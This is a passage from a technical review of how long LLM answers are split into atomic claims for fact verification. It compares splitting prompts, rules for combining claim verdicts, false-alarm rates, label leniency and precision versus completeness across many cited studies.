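| VeriScore prompt | 8.33 | 69.76% |
| Distill and Align prompt, no training | 7.75 | 69.17% |
| Distill and Align, trained | 8.14 | 71.75% |
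| Dynamic decomposition | 1.66 | 65.91% |

The trained splitter scored 6.24 points higher than the FActScore prompt while making about a third as many claims. One set of long chatbot answers inflates the FActScore average, with 72.56 claims per answer according to an earlier paper. Without that set, FActScore averages about 13 claims and the trained splitter 3.6, so the trained splitter's claims are still larger. More than half of the 6.24 points came from the new prompt, and training added 2.58. The VeriScore prompt made nearly as many claims as the trained splitter but scored two points lower, which suggests the wording of the claims matters as well as their number.

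Splitting answers into too few claims caused a different problem. With dynamic decomposition, the verifier recognised 93.69% of the supported long chatbot answers but only 8.02% of the unsupported ones. A long answer is often unsupported because of one or two details, and a search based on a large claim may miss the evidence against those details. This version of dynamic decomposition used different models from those in the other rows, so claim size may not explain the whole result.

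An experiment in the Distill and Align study gives more direct evidence on claim size. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded the splitter only for formatting and the verifier's success, it made fewer, larger claims. Macro-F1 rose from 67.46% to 72.71% on biographies like those in its training data, but fell from 68.57% to 64.94% on a set of general-knowledge questions. The full method recovered only part of that loss. Developers may therefore need to check a splitter trained for one verifier and one kind of text before using it elsewhere.

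The best claim size also depends on how the checker uses the claim. Bouchard and colleagues tested a method that uses no source. It turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian and a writer, so a model can give different answers that are all correct. A question based on the full sentence, which lists all her professions, works better because it has one complete answer.

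### What gets lost or duplicated

The examples in a splitting prompt can lead the model to split badly. O'Connor reproduces a prompt from the MiniCheck project that shows a model how to split six sentences. In one, a parkway opened after "almost two decades of community requests", but the corresponding claim leaves out "almost". Another example includes the claim "The most significant of these is in Germany", which nobody could check without knowing what "these" are. Both claims make sense next to the original sentences, which may be why such slips are easy to miss.

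How an answer is split into claims can change whether a verifier accepts it. In one example, three splitters processed a correct sentence stating Harrison Ford's date of birth, birthplace and parents, "former radio actress Dorothy and advertising executive John William 'Christopher' Ford". With the FActScore prompt, an 8-billion-parameter model produced many near-duplicate claims about the date, along with trivia such as "July is a month", and left out the parents. The VeriScore prompt produced four claims, one of which wrongly identified Dorothy as his father. The verifier rejected the sentence in both cases. The Distill and Align splitter also produced four claims but got the parents right, and the verifier accepted the sentence. Duplicates and trivia can also raise a score, since they add supported claims without adding information.

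Splitting a sentence can also remove the connection it asserts between two facts. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." It splits into "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline." The second claim lacks the time, which a verifier may need to find the right outage, and neither claim includes the causal link. A source could support both claims but give a different cause for the outage, and the check would find no error.

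Similarly, an answer might say that the library closes on Sundays because of the renovation. The notice supports both facts but not the causal link between them. To catch this error, the splitter has to keep that link as a separate claim, which is the purpose of the third step in the Distill and Align prompt.

CREDENCE tries to repair such lists before they reach the verifier. A grammar parser looks for claims that still join two statements. Pattern matching and name recognition look for missing names, dates and numbers, and a similarity score finds near-duplicates. Simple rules then split the joined claims, restore the missing items and delete the duplicates. If problems remain, the language model makes one attempt to fix the list.

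On one set of 100 sentences, the rules cut the share of Qwen3-8B's claims that still joined two statements from 8.7% to 4.0%. But Tran and colleagues had built those sentences with the same splitting logic as the rules. On 1,000 sentences that Wikipedia editors had split, the rules left the share at 6.6%. Having the model fix its own list lowered it to 5.3%. In about 4% of cases on the first set, however, this kind of repair introduced new joined claims, for instance by merging a vaccine's trial size and results back into one sentence. Repair helped more with missing details. On news text, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 84.4% of names, dates and numbers at first and 99.8% after revising its list.

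The check for missing names only requires a name to appear somewhere in the list of claims. "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" passes if another claim mentions Albert Einstein, so CREDENCE needs a separate test for unexplained pronouns. None of the three main checks would detect the loss of "almost" or "because".

These failures may be uncommon with a capable splitter. Two of the researchers on Bouchard and colleagues' study took 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had split from 15 answers and compared them with the original text. They found that 409 claims (99.8%) were faithful to the answer, 397 could stand alone, and only three claims were missing.

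The answers were biographies and collections of facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements, which probably contain few arguments or causal explanations. The researchers judged the claims one at a time and did not count duplicates, record whether connections between facts had survived, or test whether the claims were a suitable size for the verifier. The audit also didn't cover the later step that discards subjective claims, so it can't show how often that step removes a checkable error before verification.

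## Combining the verdicts on single claims

After judging each claim, the system still has to decide whether to accept the answer. Suppose the verifier gives nine of an answer's ten claims a 0.95 probability of being supported and the tenth 0.30. The answer's score can be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.90, depending on how the system combines these probabilities.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | What the score estimates |
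|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.95⁹ × 0.30 | 0.19 | The chance that every claim is supported |
| Minimum | Lowest of the ten | 0.30 | How doubtful the weakest claim is |
| Mean | (9 × 0.95 + 0.30) / 10 | 0.885 | The expected share of supported claims |
| Share of supported claims | 9 of 10 above a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.90 | The share of claims that passed the check |

### What each rule measures

The product of the claim scores suits an answer that has to be right throughout, such as instructions for taking a medicine. George and Stuhlmüller's Factored Verification uses it. The product falls as answers get longer, even if no claim is weak, so twenty claims at 0.95 give only 0.36. The minimum score doesn't have this problem, and it identifies the claim most worth rechecking. But it ignores all the other claims, so an answer with ten claims at 0.30 scores the same as an answer with one claim at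 0.30 and nine stronger ones. If the verifier returns only yes or no, both methods fail the answer when any claim fails.

A mean confidence of 0.885 across ten claims implies that about 1.15 of them are unsupported, but it can't distinguish one very doubtful claim from mild doubt about all ten. The share of supported claims, which FActScore uses, also discards the verifier's confidence in each claim, so a claim at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) points out that yes-or-no verdicts cannot record partial support. Adding "unsure" as a third verdict helps a little, but a judge that overuses it can inflate the score or make it meaningless.

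The choice of rule also affects what a model learns if developers train it on the combined score. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model states its confidence in each claim, and training rewards it when the combined confidence is high for a right final answer or low for a wrong one. Under the product rule, ten claims at 80% combine to 11%. That is already suitably low for a wrong answer, so training does little to correct inflated confidence in the individual claims. Under the minimum rule, the model can reach 11% only by rating at least one claim that low, which encourages it to find the weakest step.

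Several rules fall between the mean and the minimum. The power mean covers a whole family of them:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With *p* = 1, the power mean is the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is 0.85 for the ten claims. With *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, 0.78, and as *p* falls further, it approaches the lowest score. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) compared several such rules and got the best results from the harmonic mean. Using the highest sentence score worked poorly on answers that mixed correct and hallucinated sentences.

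In the example, the weak claim barely lowers even the geometric mean. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore combines this mean with a veto that fails the whole answer if the evidence against any claim outweighs the evidence for it.

None of these rules accounts for how much a claim matters. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on 230 financial requests, deducts 3 points for a minor factual error, 12 for one that weakens an important fact or comparison, and 25 for one that reverses the main conclusion. An error that reverses the main conclusion also caps the score at 60 out of 100. If several false claims stem from the same mistake, the benchmark deducts points only once. This scoring agreed with experts' comparisons of pairs of answers 73.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a flat deduction of 8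 points per hallucinated claim. The difference was larger, 66.1% against 54.7%, on pairs whose order changed once the score included the claim check.

Developers who report a score for a whole model must also choose between averaging the scores of its answers and pooling the claims from all of them. *DisasterVLG* (2026) averages over answers for its main scores but pools all claims for its breakdown of errors, and notes that pooling gives long answers more weight. If one answer has one of its two claims supported and another has all eighteen supported, the average over answers is 75%, while the pooled share is 95%.

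### How false alarms grow with length

Under the strict rule, a long answer gives the verifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of good claims, it flags an answer with *n* good claims with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False alarms per good claim | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
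| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99% |

A verifier that wrongly flags only 5% of good claims would therefore reject 64% of flawless answers with 20 claims. To reject only 5% of those answers, it could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of good claims. A developer could get closer to that rate by raising the verifier's threshold for flagging a claim, but it would then miss more real errors.

Even 5% may be an underestimate. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two verifiers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported, and a language model flagged 11.0%. They disagreed on 22.4% of the claims, so at least one of them was wrong about more than a tenth of the claims, though some of those mistakes may have been failures to flag unsupported claims.

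Missed errors accumulate in the same way. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert review of 100 claims that a verifier had accepted, five of which were wrong. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the study estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. At that rate, an answer with 20 accepted claims would contain at least one error about 48% of the time. Accepted claims that a second judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% of the others, so the disputed claims are good candidates for human review.

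### When errors are linked

The product rule and the calculations above assume independence, meaning that an error in one claim, or in the verdict on it, does not change the chance of an error in the next. This assumption is often false in real checks. For instance, if a search fails to find the library's notice, the verifier may flag every claim that depends on it.

Without that assumption, the 64% could be as low as 5% if the false alarms always came together in the same answers, or as high as 100% if every answer got exactly one. Similarly, the chance that all ten claims in the opening example are supported could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30, so the lowest of the ten claims' probabilities is the most optimistic estimate of that chance. The mean does not depend on the assumption, because links between errors do not change the expected share of supported claims.

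Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so fewer answers contain an error than if errors were independent. Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in two agent programs, which produced almost the same share of hallucinated claims. They count a claim as hallucinated if the agent's own records do not support it and outside evidence refutes it.

| Agent program | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one | Expected if independent |
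|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSH | 82 | 0.61% | 31% | 39% |
| Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 42% | 55% |

The last column applies the formula above to the average answer length. Differences in answer length may explain some of the gap. Clustering reduces but does not remove the effect of length, since the program with longer answers still had more answers with an error.

Such clusters don't seem to arise mainly because one error leads to the next. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found a correlation of only about 0.1 between neighbouring claims in GPT-4o's biographies. When they put a false statement into the first sentence, the share of supported claims in the second fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Errors can still cluster in some biographies, because the correlation measures errors relative to each biography's average and so leaves out the difference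 between good and bad biographies.

Longer answers can also contain a higher share of errors. In the same study, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model was running out of facts it had learned well. On another dataset, *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in errors towards the end of answers.

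### Do human labels follow the strict rule?

Developers often test a check on summaries that are each labeled "faithful" or "unfaithful" as a whole. They usually assume that one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether the labels follow this rule.

Zhang and colleagues used four benchmarks and five open-weight judges (Qwen3 in three sizes, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B). Each judge marked every sentence of a summary as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They then scored each summary by the minimum of its marks, which is the strict rule, and by the mean, which gives partial credit. With perfect judges and strict labels, the minimum would match the labels exactly and the mean would not. If the mean matches the labels at least as well as the minimum does, the labels are probably lenient about some single errors. They call this tendency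 "Averaging Bias".

They also looked for summaries labeled "faithful" that contained a sentence all five judges had flagged, and reviewed a sample of those sentences by hand. In the table, the correlations with the labels are averages over the five judges.

| Benchmark | Correlation, minimum | Correlation, mean | Judges for which the mean did better | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
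|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.27 | 0.27 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.13 | 0.20 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.35 | 0.36 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.28 | 0.37 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The pattern is clear on two benchmarks and mixed on the other two, but mixed results do not prove that the labels are strict. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher than the minimum's even when 60% of the labels followed a lenient rule.

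Zhang and colleagues also split about 10,000 human-labelled sentences from two other datasets into smaller claims. The mean again matched the labels better, for every judge on both datasets. In one sentence labelled faithful, sales-tax collection was said to have risen by 40%. According to the source, it had risen to 40%, from 32% a year earlier. But human reviewers confirmed only 9 of the 20 flagged sentence-level cases they checked.

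Inaccurate judges could produce the same pattern even if the labels were strict. A single false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly. Zhang and colleagues calculated that their test tolerates judge errors on up to 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and any rate below 50% on the other two benchmarks. They estimated the actual rates from 25 hand-labelled summaries per benchmark, and every estimate was below the limit. But the samples are so small that the 95% intervals extend above the limit for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN and three on AggreFact-Other. The calculation also assumes that sentences, and the judges' mistakes about them, are independent.

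The 40% figure for AggreFact-Other needs particular caution because many of the benchmark's texts are not summaries, and automatic sentence splitting often broke them into fragments. In the hand-labelled sample, 54% of the sentences were too fragmentary or unclear to judge. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the flagged sentences themselves, and their review covered only 69 summaries across the four benchmarks, including six from DiverSumm.

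Averaging also may not be the cause. HaluEval treats existing news summaries as faithful without having annotators check them, and its false summaries were written by ChatGPT. The confirmed errors there show that the news summaries were often not faithful, but they are not evidence of how people judge a summary. In several other datasets, annotators marked errors in individual sentences or phrases, and the benchmark's builders then applied the strict rule. Annotators probably missed the errors that remained in those datasets, rather than excused them. The study is therefore better evidence that some "faithful" summaries contain errors than that people average.

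### Why a strict check can look worse

Lenient labels lower a check's score for finding small errors. Suppose that out of 100 summaries, 60 have no errors, 20 have one unsupported claim each, and 20 are badly wrong. The first two groups are labelled acceptable. A perfect strict check rejects 40 summaries. The benchmark counts 20 of these correct rejections as false alarms, so the check's measured accuracy is 80%. A lenient check that allows one unsupported claim per summary scores 100%, although it misses half of the summaries that contain an error.

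This may have affected earlier design choices. *SummaC* (2021) uses the mean of sentence scores rather than the minimum because the mean had higher balanced accuracy against human labels (72.1% vs. 68.8%). The mean may have done better because the labels were lenient, because it is less sensitive to noise in the sentence scores, or both. A comparison with whole-summary labels can't separate these explanations.

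Labels can also be too strict. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 claims and other short statements from 14 benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Most of their corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers.

More detailed labelling avoids some of these problems. Ding and colleagues had two people label each sentence of a summary and give evidence for any they marked as unfaithful. Five models then judged the same sentences, and the annotators rechecked their labels wherever any model disagreed. With a label for every sentence, developers can apply the strict rule themselves and see how much of a check's score depends on it.

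## Whether splitting makes detection more accurate

Splitting a text into claims doesn't reliably make a verifier better at finding errors. In controlled tests, it has helped when the verifier was weak, when the text was long, or when each claim came with its own evidence. With stronger verifiers and short texts, it has often made no difference or lowered accuracy.

A controlled test keeps the texts, labels and verifier the same and changes only the splitting. Scores from separate benchmarks can't replace this test because, as Belikova and Rykov point out, claim-level scores partly depend on how the text was split.

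### Conflicting early results

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) ran such a test in *MiniCheck* on about 13,000 human-labelled claims, mostly sentences that models had written, each with a document to check it against. The verifier judged each sentence either whole or after a model had split it, usually into two to four smaller claims. A split sentence passed only if the verifier accepted every smaller claim.

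GPT-4's balanced accuracy was 75.3% without splitting and 75.6% with it, while the cost of the test rose from $107 to $212. Of seven small specialised verifiers, four improved and three got worse, with changes ranging from −3.3 to +1.2 points. The main MiniCheck model lost 1.4 points, possibly because it was trained on examples that required checking several facts at once.

Under this strict rule, false alarms and lenient human labels may have hidden some of the benefit of splitting. The test supplied the documents, so it didn't measure whether splitting helps a search program find them. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting for verification until it clearly improves accuracy, but accept that it may be necessary for search.

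*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) describes other results, which were mixed. The WiCE paper, which introduced a dataset of Wikipedia claims, had reported gains from splitting with an older verifier. Tang and colleagues used the same data and splitting method with different verifiers and found no consistent benefit. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers, splitting raised accuracy when ChatGPT was the verifier but lowered it when GPT-4 was.

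### Accuracy gained and noise added

Hu and colleagues suspected that the verifier's strength explained the conflict. They used GPT-4o-mini to split each text into claims, searched Wikipedia or Google for evidence on each claim, and gave the claims to one of three verifiers. These were AlignScore, a small classifier; a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck; and GPT-4o-mini, a general model. They combined the claims' scores with the harmonic mean and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. When they didn't split a text, they used the whole text as both the search query and the claim to verify.

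The table shows balanced accuracy without splitting and the change, in percentage points, with two of the splitting prompts. The VeriScore prompt produces fewer claims than the FActScore prompt.

| Verifier | Texts | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Wikipedia claims | 54.8% | −2.6 | +2.1 |
| AlignScore | Political claims | 51.4% | +2.6 | +5.1 |
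| AlignScore | ChatGPT answers | 50.9% | +5.2 | +3.7 |
| AlignScore | Bing Chat answers | 50.2% | +1.5 | +2.8 |
| MiniCheck | Wikipedia claims | 80.0% | −5.3 | −8.9 |
| MiniCheck | Political claims | 59.5% | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | +2.1 | −0.6 |
| MiniCheck | Bing Chat answers | 52.2% | +4.7 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Political claims | 58.4% | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | +2.0 | −7.4 |
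| GPT-4o-mini | Bing Chat answers | 54.6% | −0.4 | −5.0 |

The FActScore prompt helped AlignScore on all four sets of texts and hurt the two stronger verifiers on every set. This fits the explanation, although AlignScore was close to guessing with or without the prompt. The VeriScore prompt had mixed effects. Each set contains only 184 to 400 texts, so some of the differences come from just a few texts. A two-point change on the ChatGPT answers, for example, is about four answers.

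Hu and colleagues also report F1 scores, and some of those gains are misleading. With the FActScore prompt, MiniCheck's F1 on the ChatGPT answers rose from 48.1% to 67.5%, even though its balanced accuracy fell slightly. MiniCheck had become more lenient, accepting 81% of the supported answers, up from 38%, but rejecting only 32% of the unsupported ones, down from 75%. GPT-4o-mini became stricter on the same answers, accepting 47% of the supported ones, down from 79%. Splitting can therefore change how readily a system accepts answers without making it better at distinguishing supported answers from unsupported ones. A developer could get a similar shift more easily by changing the cut-off for accepting an answer.

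The researchers inspected cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting, and found four kinds of error.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | A claim that other countries had proved US regulators wrong about a COVID drug became "Other countries have proved something" |
| Ambiguity | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" doesn't name the bacterium, which causes tuberculosis |
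| Over-splitting | An answer about a fighter aircraft produced the claim "I am an AI language model" |
| Altered meaning | A false statement that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank became a claim that they did not |

An altered meaning can be the most damaging of these. In the World Bank example, the splitter corrected the mistake instead of passing it on, so a verifier would accept the new claims and the false statement would go undetected.

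The FActScore prompt tended to split text too finely, and the VeriScore prompt tended to omit information. When a model reviewed the FActScore claims for these errors and rewrote them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it achieved without splitting. The prompt for this revision also let the model leave a text unsplit, so some of the improvement may have come from splitting less.

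Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with two formulas:

accuracy without splitting = A(k₀) · (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(k₁) · (1 − D) · (1 − R)

Here *A(k)* is the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity *k*, which is *k₀* for the whole text and *k₁* for a typical claim. The chance that a single search misleads the verifier is *e*. Splitting replaces *e* with *R*, the accumulated chance over all the searches, and adds *D*, the chance of an error in the splitting.

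Suppose that *e* is 5% and that the two noise factors for the split text multiply to 0.85. Splitting then raises the accuracy of a weak verifier that is right on 60% of whole texts and 80% of single claims from 57% to 68%. A strong verifier that is right on 85% of whole texts and 90% of single claims drops from about 81% to about 77%, because splitting helps it less but adds the same noise. The formulas are only a sketch, since they assume that every slip makes the verdict wrong, and the researchers never measured *D* or *R* directly.

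They tested the prediction that longer texts gain more from splitting. They made 3,000 texts, each containing one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers, and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts of five sentences, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four pieces, then fell to 0.79 with nine. For texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of pieces was generally no larger than the number of sentences, far fewer than the FActScore prompt produces.

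Another of their tests is less convincing because some of its labels may be wrong. Splitting lowered MiniCheck's accuracy on the original Wikipedia claims, but raised it by up to one point when the preceding sentences were added to each claim. The longer texts kept the original claims' labels, whether or not the added sentences were supported. Accuracy without splitting dropped from 80.0% to 55.5%, and unreliable labels may account for part of that drop.

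### Giving each claim its own evidence

Splitting also creates the problem of deciding which evidence belongs to which claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how much this matters. They split 399 complex rumours, posted on Twitter during five news events, into 1,169 claims. Three PhD students read news articles from around the time of each event, marked the sentences that bore on each claim, and labelled the claim true, false or unverified. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. The test excluded rumours whose truth was still unresolved.

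They varied the evidence and the verdicts they gave the model. Each claim came either with only the sentences the students had marked as its evidence, or with all the evidence for the rumour, repeated after every claim. They also gave the model the students' verdicts on the claims, its own verdicts, or none.

| What the model received | Verdicts on the claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour, all evidence | None | 0.564 |
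| Claims, all evidence repeated | Students' | 0.587 |
| Claims, own evidence | Students' | 0.627 |
| Claims, all evidence repeated | None | 0.581 |
| Claims, own evidence | None | 0.549 |
| Claims, all evidence repeated | Qwen3-14B's | 0.434 |
| Claims, own evidence | Qwen3-14B's | 0.596 |

Splitting rumours into claims raised the score by 0.0625 when each claim had its own evidence and a verdict from a student. When the evidence was repeated across claims, the gain was 0.0229, which could be due to chance. The larger gain depended on human work that a deployed system would have to do itself. When the researchers removed the students' verdicts, claims with their own evidence scored lower than the unsplit rumours.

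The setup closest to ordinary use in Akhter and colleagues' tests combined repeated evidence with the model's own verdicts, and it produced the worst result in the table. The model's verdicts did much less damage when each claim had its own evidence, but people had still chosen that evidence. The score of 0.596 is also weak evidence of an improvement over 0.564, because it varied considerably between runs and came from a smaller held-out part of the data.

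Even the best score, 0.627, is surprisingly low, since a model given the correct verdict on each part of a rumour should have little left to work out. Either the model combined the verdicts badly, or the labels on whole rumours don't follow from the labels on their parts. In the second case, there would be a limit to how much better verification of single claims could improve the score.

The researchers also tested splitting on two fact-checking datasets that had no human verdicts or evidence for each smaller claim, so they repeated all the evidence for each one. Splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on 1,181 complex claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and by 0.011 on 163 claims about COVID-19, a drop that could be chance. Repeating the evidence makes the input longer without indicating which passage to use for which claim.

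Sub-questions can cause a related problem by drawing a model towards side issues. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) tested this on QuanTemp, a benchmark with 2,495 test claims about quantities and dates. Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten lines of reasoning about each claim, with or without first splitting it into yes-or-no questions. The system then took either the majority verdict or the verdict from the reasoning that a small trained model rated highest.

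Sub-questions lowered the trained model's macro-F1 from 53.2% to 51.8% and barely changed the majority vote's, which went from 46.2% to 46.4%. The trained model's largest loss was on claims labelled "conflicting", where F1 fell from 40.3% to 35.2%. Splitting might have seemed most useful for these claims, since they can be partly right and partly wrong.

Chungkham and colleagues blame "reasoning drift", their term for a model abandoning a sound line of reasoning because it misreads or over-analyses the evidence. In one case, the evidence gave the amount Kenyans abroad had sent home both as 400 billion shillings and as the equivalent in dollars, and the model treated the two figures as a conflict. Such drift affected about 34% of 100 sampled claims, but the researchers don't report how often sub-questions caused it. They also suggest that ten separate lines of reasoning already cover the different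 aspects of a claim, so sub-questions would add little.

### What an answer leaves out

All these tests ask whether the statements in a text are true or supported. An answer can pass that test and still leave out something important, so a check may need to measure two quantities:

precision = supported claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

completeness = reference claims that the answer covers / all claims in the reference

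Three of the five claims in the answer about the Harlow Street library were supported, so its precision was 60%. The reference, meaning the text that the answer should cover, is the library's notice. It contains six claims: the March reopening, the cost, the 120 seats, the earlier 80 seats, the weekday hours and the Sunday closing. The answer covered three of these, so its completeness was 50%. If the answer had said only "The library reopened in March", its precision would have been 100% and its completeness 17%.

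A list of the answer's claims can't show that the opening hours are missing, but a list of the notice's claims includes them.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this matters. A judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that omitted part of the reference counted as partially supported. The test compared four sets of instructions, each carried out in a single call:

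- **Split the answer:** list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference.
- **Rubric:** judge the whole candidate on correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style, without listing claims.
- **Split the reference:** list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Split both:** make both lists.

The questions came from three datasets, with 200 questions and 400 candidate answers for each. Half the candidates were exact copies of the reference. For TruthfulQA, the other half were false answers. ASQA contains ambiguous questions with several correct short answers, and QAMPARI contains questions whose answer is a list. For both, Zhang made the other candidates by keeping only the first half of the correct answers.

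The table gives accuracy on ASQA for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite with all four designs, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only answer splitting and the rubric.

| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.75% | 56.50% | 55.00% | 71.50% |
| Rubric | 85.00% | 72.00% | 69.75% | 81.00% |
| Split the reference | 97.50% | 93.25% | 86.75% | Not tested |
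| Split both | 90.00% | 80.25% | 75.50% | Not tested |

Splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the rubric, and splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.25 points more accurate. Nearly all of the difference came from the incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16.0% of them as incomplete when it split the answer, 46.5% with the rubric and 87.0% when it split the reference.

One question was when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began. According to the reference, work on the bridge started on 28 July 1923 and work on the arch on 26 October 1928. The candidate answer gave only the 1923 date. When Opus 4.6 split the answer into claims, it labelled the answer supported, because the only date given was correct. When it used the rubric or the reference's claims, it labelled the answer partially supported.

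The comparison between answer splitting and the rubric was slightly unfair, because the rubric mentioned completeness and the main answer-splitting prompt didn't. Zhang also tried an answer-splitting prompt that explicitly asked for completeness, on 50 of the ASQA candidates. Opus 4.6 still scored 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the rubric. Telling a judge to look for omissions seems to help less than giving it a list that includes the omitted points. Splitting both the answer and the reference used about a third more tokens than splitting the reference alone, and was less accurate on ASQA for all three judges.

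On QAMPARI, splitting the answer was again less accurate than the rubric, by 1.75 to 7 points. The rubric scored above 99% for every judge, so splitting the reference could barely improve on it.

The order changed on TruthfulQA, where answer splitting scored 0.5 to 3.25 points higher than the rubric. The difference was statistically clear for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6. Faulty candidates in this dataset contradict the reference instead of omitting part of it. For example, one candidate answer was that people have to drive on the right side of the road, but according to the reference, this depends on the country. Opus 4.6 correctly rejected this candidate when it split the answer, but gave it partial credit under the rubric. Zhang hypothesizes that comparing claims one at a time makes contradictions easier to see.

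### When the labels reward completeness

The size of the ASQA result depends on how Zhang made the labels. Zhang designed the incomplete candidates to omit about half of the reference's short answers, and a judge that splits the reference into parts checks for such omissions. High accuracy therefore shows that the judge can enforce strict completeness, but not that people would want it to.

Zhang's hand labels for 60 of the candidates, 20 from each dataset, were more lenient than the constructed ones. The two differed on nine ASQA candidates, all of which Zhang considered supported. One gave 6 December 1865 as the date when US states ratified the 13th Amendment, which answers the question. Its constructed label was "partially supported" because the reference also covered the amendment's earlier passage through Congress.

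Those nine labels reversed the ranking of the designs for all three judges. Each cell shows the number of correct verdicts out of 60, first under the constructed labels and then under Zhang's.

| Judge | Split the answer | Rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 53, then 54 | 55, then 52 | 59, then 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49, then 54 | 50, then 53 | 56, then 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 48, then 55 | 50, then 53 | 55, then 52 |

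When scored against the hand labels, splitting the answer beats the rubric by only one or two candidates. One person did the labelling and may have seen the judges' verdicts, so we can't tell from these results which design people would generally prefer. The results do show that a modest change in what counts as a good answer can change which design looks best.

Another test used 100 answers that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had written to ASQA questions. Judges that split the reference accepted 19% to 36% of the full answers. Nobody had checked those answers against the references, so some were probably incomplete. Still, a developer who filtered answers this way would reject most of what two capable models wrote. For every judge, the rubric agreed with the labels more often than answer splitting did, but the labels were poor, since a quarter of the supposedly shortened answers were full answers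 with an extra full stop.

A model checking its own answer usually has no reference answer to split. It could split the source instead, but a source normally contains much more than the user asked for. If the source is a library notice, someone who wants to know when to visit doesn't need the cost of the renovation, and a check that required every claim in the notice would penalise a good short answer. The checker first has to work out which parts of the source the answer needs, much as a rubric writer does when choosing criteria, and it can make mistakes at that step too.

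### When splitting is worth its cost

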